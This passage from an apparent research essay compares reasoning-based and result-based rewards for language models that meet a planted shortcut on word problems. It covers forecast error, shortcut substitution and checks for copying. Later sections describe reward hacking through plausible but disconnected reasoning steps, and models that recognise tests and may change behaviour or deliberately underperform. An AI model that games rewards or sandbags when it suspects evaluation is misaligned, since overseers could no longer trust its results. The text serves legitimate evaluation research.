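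However, the judge counted any web search on a mathematics problem as unnecessary, and half of the training questions were mathematics problems. Training had therefore penalized almost exactly what the test measured. The grade-school problems came from a different dataset than the training problems, and no mathematics problem had the tag in training, so the result shows that the penalty's effect extended to new mathematics problems, including tagged ones. Testing whether the model had learned when searching is useful would require kinds of questions that were absent from training.

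### Four kinds of shift

A claim about generalisation in general needs shifts of every kind, including those that put the approved method at a disadvantage:

| | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved method works** | New stories, numbered as before | Same stories, wrong last digits |
| **Approved method fails** | A quantity missing from each story, right last digits | A quantity missing from each story, wrong last digits |

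The solver scores 94% in the top row and about 20% in the bottom row. The copier scores 100% in the left column and 0% in the right one. If all four kinds of shift were equally common, the solver would average 57% and the copier 50%. If instead 70% of shifts broke neither route, 20% broke only the approved method, 5% broke only the shortcut and 5% broke both, the solver would average 75.5% and the copier 90%.

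A planted-shortcut experiment cannot show which mix of shifts is realistic, because it deliberately uses only shifts that break the shortcut and preserve the approved method. Such shifts help identify which of the two a model used, but they cannot be used to estimate how well each would perform in other settings.

### Predictability as forecast error

The argument by Ought and OpenAI is more about whether people can anticipate what a model will do than about accuracy. If a model rewarded for its reasoning fails when a quantity is missing, the failure supports this argument, because anyone who tried the approved method would have expected it. An experimenter can therefore avoid much of the objection by testing how well people predict the model's behavior instead of comparing accuracy scores.

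Forecasters should record the accuracy they expect on each shift before anyone runs the test. People who have not seen the models should choose the shifts, since someone who knows that a model copies digits could easily pick shifts that make it look erratic. The experimenter can then calculate the average gap between forecast and observed accuracy. For *n* shifts with forecasts *f* and observed accuracies *o*,

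forecast error = (|*f*₁ − *o*₁| + … + |*f*ₙ − *o*ₙ|)/*n*.

In the invented results below, the forecasters know the approved method but not the planted digit, so they make the same forecast for both models.

| What the shift breaks | Forecast | Reasoning-rewarded model | Result-rewarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither route | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Shortcut only | 94% | 91% | 56% |
| Approved method only | 20% | 22% | 88% |
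| Both routes | 20% | 18% | 4% |
| **Mean accuracy** | | 56% | 61% |
| **Forecast error** | | 2 points | 31 points |

The result-rewarded model is more accurate on average, but the forecasts for it are far worse. It copies the digit on most problems it cannot solve, which helps when a quantity is missing and the digit is right.

The result also depends on what the forecasters know. If they knew that the model copies digits, they might forecast 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%. Their error would fall to 19 points, and they could reduce it further if they also knew how often the model copies. The experimenter should therefore use one group that knows about the cue and another that doesn't. The uninformed group is closer to real use, where people seldom know which shortcuts a model has learned.

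A model can have low forecast error without being useful. A model that guesses on every item will reliably score 20%, so the experimenter should report accuracy too. Overall accuracy can also match a forecast by coincidence, for example if a model gets the expected number of items right but not the expected ones. Asking forecasters to predict which option the model will choose on a sample of items would detect this.

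### Direct comparisons of the two rewards

Existing comparisons mostly report accuracy, not forecasts. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares result rewards with reasoning rewards on 472 mathematics problems, first with ordinary rules and then with altered ones. One altered rule puts addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. The shortcut is the habit of using the ordinary rules, which the models learned before the experiment.

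With result rewards, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 79.2% under the ordinary rules to 43.6% under the altered ones. With reasoning rewards, it fell only from 81.1% to 73.4%. Two other models' accuracy fell by 24 to 30 points with result rewards and by about 11 points with reasoning rewards. The two versions of each model did about equally well under the ordinary rules, so a large difference in general skill is unlikely to explain the results.

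The paper gives few details about training, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues suggest that a step checker could penalise the exact step where a model returns to the ordinary rules. If their checker did this during training, the altered rules were not new to the reasoning-rewarded models, and the test measured practice as well as generalisation.

Two other papers support adding a reasoning reward, but not dropping the result reward. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), adding checks of the steps to the result reward made models use shortcuts less and improve more reliably on problems longer than those in training. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with only a result reward made models worse at abductive problems, which involve working back from an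 observation to an explanation. Giving the reasoning a 20% weight in the reward was enough to reverse the decline.

A study without a shifted test shows why rewarding both reasoning and results might work better than rewarding either alone. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on grade-school word problems. It solved 63.7% of test problems after training with reasoning reward alone and 53.8% after training with result reward alone. But in a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the reasoning-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% of the result-rewarded model's. When training combined the two rewards, with 90% of the weight on reasoning, 60% of solutions were well formed.

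The paper's table contradicts the abstract's claim that the reasoning-only reward produced more valid steps. The sample is small, but the reward's design makes the table's result plausible. The reward compared each step's calculation with a reference solution, so a model could earn credit for correct calculations that did not form a coherent argument. The reference solutions also gave the model trained with this reward more information than final answers alone, which might explain its higher accuracy.

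How well result-rewarded models perform also depends on how long they can reason during training. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, rewarded only final answers and varied the length limit on the models' reasoning. With longer limits, accuracy on unfamiliar mathematical topics could keep rising after accuracy on the training topics had levelled off. A fair comparison should therefore train both models with the same limit and try more than one limit. Otherwise, an effect of the limit may be mistaken for an effect of the reward.

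### What the theories assume

Chen and colleagues also offer a theory of why the rewards should differ. They assume that the shortcut predicts the training reward so well that the real logic of the problem adds nothing to the prediction, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Both assumptions fit the word problems. They conclude that result rewards favour solutions based on the shortcut, although their proof doesn't show that training must produce such a solution.

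They then derive a lower limit on the error of a model that relies on the shortcut. If the shortcut works on a share η of new problems and the average error on the others is at least δ, the overall error is at least (1 − η)δ. More training data of the same kind doesn't change η, so it doesn't lower the limit.

Their case for reasoning rewards depends on a much stronger assumption, that a shortcut cannot produce valid steps. Under that assumption, rewarding valid steps rules out the shortcut almost by definition. But a model can write sound steps and still copy the digit, or use the digit to learn that the answer is 55 and then write steps that lead to it. The theorem assumes that reasoning rewards prevent this, so it cannot be used to show whether they do.

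*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding only results can sometimes teach a model to check reasoning. The models read a solution, labelled each step as right or wrong, and gave a verdict on the whole solution. Only the verdict affected the reward, yet one model's score for finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

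Their explanation is that accurate verdicts require information about the steps. They show that the model's reasoning must contain at least this much of it:

uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning − uncertainty from remaining mistakes − uncertainty left once the status of every step is known.

Suppose that half of the solutions are right, the model cannot tell which without reasoning, and knowing which steps are valid determines the verdict. The first term is then 1 bit and the last is 0. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, the middle term is about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. Now suppose that each problem comes with a reference number whose last digit reveals the right option. The model can compare the solution's chosen option with that digit, so the first term drops to 0 and the reasoning is no longer guaranteed to contain any information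 about the steps. Fan and colleagues note that shortcuts weaken their result in this way. Their theory is therefore compatible with that of Chen and colleagues, since it offers no guarantee for result rewards when a planted shortcut is available.

Xue and colleagues attribute the benefit of longer reasoning partly to repeating one operation. Suppose a learner has to predict the next number in the loop 0 → 1 → 2 → 0, but never sees what follows 2. If it can use any rule, it might give any answer for 2. If it has to reach each answer by applying the same rule exactly four times, the only possibility that fits the first two transitions also takes 2 to 0, so repetition excludes the wrong answers without any new data. A length limit constrains a language model much less, because the model can stop early. A model that copies the digit needs very little of the permitted length, so this argument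 gives little reason to expect that a longer limit would stop it copying.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A model that stops using the planted digit may start using something else. Two papers from 2023 found this happening with training methods designed to discourage a known shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues made pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. Ordinary training produced a network with 97.6% accuracy on similar pictures. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 when only the object was, and by 69.2 when both were. Breaking one shortcut at a time therefore greatly understated how much the network relied on the two together.

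The researchers then tried methods that used labels for the nearby object to discourage the model from relying on that object. With one of these methods, a misleading object no longer lowered accuracy, but a misleading background lowered it by 60.2 points, almost four times as much as before. An experimenter who tested only the object would have reported that the method worked completely.

*When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) found the same effect in language models. In one task, the model had to distinguish sentence pairs containing synonyms from pairs containing antonyms. The known cue was a particular word, and the hidden cue was whether both sentences began with the same phrase. When the researchers gave less weight to training examples containing the known cue, the model's agreement with that cue fell from 90.2% to 48.6%, close to the 50% expected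 by chance. Its agreement with the hidden cue rose from 75.0% to 99.9%, and its accuracy on sentences with neither cue barely changed. The effect was much smaller on an easier task, comparing two numbers.

Neither paper tested reasoning rewards, which might discourage several shortcuts at once. An experimenter could check this by planting a second cue not mentioned in the reasoning reward, then breaking each cue separately and both together.

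Natural shortcuts are also common in tests of current models. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 answers by eleven models to difficult science and mathematics problems. They looked for correct answers reached by guessing, numerical search or similar methods instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Depending on the model, these made up between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct. In one problem, the task was to find six consecutive primes with a given product. A model estimated their size by taking the sixth root of the product, then tried nearby primes until the product matched.

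These percentages are uncertain because they come from a panel of language models. On 300 solutions that experts had labelled, the panel wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate ones and missed 39% of the shortcuts. Ren and colleagues therefore call all their figures lower bounds, but at these error rates that holds only if more than about 30% of solutions use a shortcut. Below that level, false alarms outnumber misses, and the panel would overestimate the share of solutions that use one.

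A separate experiment provides some support. The researchers told models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up. With the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing answers that the panel considered illegitimate.

Generating new problems by computer may not remove shortcuts either. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLADDER, a program that produces yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Many of these questions can be answered just by comparing the first two probabilities. A random forest, a simple statistical model that cannot reason about causes, reached 87% accuracy using superficial features of the text. When the researchers removed probabilities needed to calculate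 the answers, language models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the language models probably learned CLADDER's patterns from published examples, but one of their results fits this explanation less well. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing, while the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1%. If the language models had learned the same patterns as the random forest, they should have done better. They may have learned different patterns, or they may have found the new questions difficult for another reason.

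The random forest is still a useful check for the word problems. Before training any language model, the experimenter can remove the reference numbers from the items and train the forest only on surface features, such as story length and the order of the options. If it scores well above 20%, the generator has created a second shortcut, and even a model that ignores the digit may not be using the approved method.

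### Approved-looking steps

Shortcuts can also survive in reasoning that looks correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that were rewarded step by step and learned to write convincing steps with no real connection to their final answers. Ren and colleagues point out that a checker may approve every step of a numerical search because each calculation is right, even though the search replaces the required reasoning. A step checker for the word problems therefore has to test both that each step is correct and that the steps together form the approved method.

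Rewarding both reasoning and results can also go wrong. *RightDiff* (2026) describes models that learn to compare two responses and explain which is better. As in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, rewarding only the verdict made the explanations steadily worse, even though the model earned about as much reward for its verdicts as one also rewarded for its explanations. Simply adding a reward for the explanation worked poorly too, because a model could earn it with plausible comments while choosing the wrong response. For the word problems, the reward could depend on whether the chosen option matches the calculated result. But on the original items, copying the digit always leads to that option too, so this rule cannot detect copying during training.

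Editing the written reasoning can provide better evidence. The experimenter can let a model solve the original bakery problem, change its written result from 55 to 65, and ask it to choose an option. If the model uses the written result, it should choose option 5. If it still chooses option 4, it may be reading the digit, although it may also have noticed the altered calculation. Repeating the edit with the digit masked would help separate these explanations, because the model could no longer read the digit.

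### When a model recognises a test

Unusual items may make a model suspect a test and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a classification of the signs that prompt this suspicion, including artificial-looking names or code, resemblance to a known benchmark, and inferences about the purpose of a question. As the title indicates, larger models depend less on format and more on context. Making the shifted items look ordinary may therefore not stop the largest models from suspecting a test.

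A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the comparison in either direction. A result-rewarded model that suspects a test of honesty might stop copying, and the experimenter would then underestimate how often it copies elsewhere. A model might also deliberately do badly, which would look like a failure to follow the approved method. Word problems with missing quantities or altered arithmetic are probably the most likely to raise suspicion. A wrong last digit in the reference number is harder to notice, because the number looks normal and the model has to solve the problem to see the error.

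A model can recognise a test question without believing that someone is evaluating it. A word problem with five options looks like an exam question whether or not anyone has changed its digit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore scores these two beliefs separately in written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise argues against treating evaluation awareness as a single ability.

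The experimenter can count both kinds of remark on the original and shifted items. If each kind is as common on the shifted items as on the originals, the shift has probably not made the model more suspicious, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The experimenter can also place some of the same problems in ordinary requests, such as a baker asking how many rolls are left, with the options and reference number on an order form. If the model copies about as often in these requests, recognition of the test is unlikely to explain the result.
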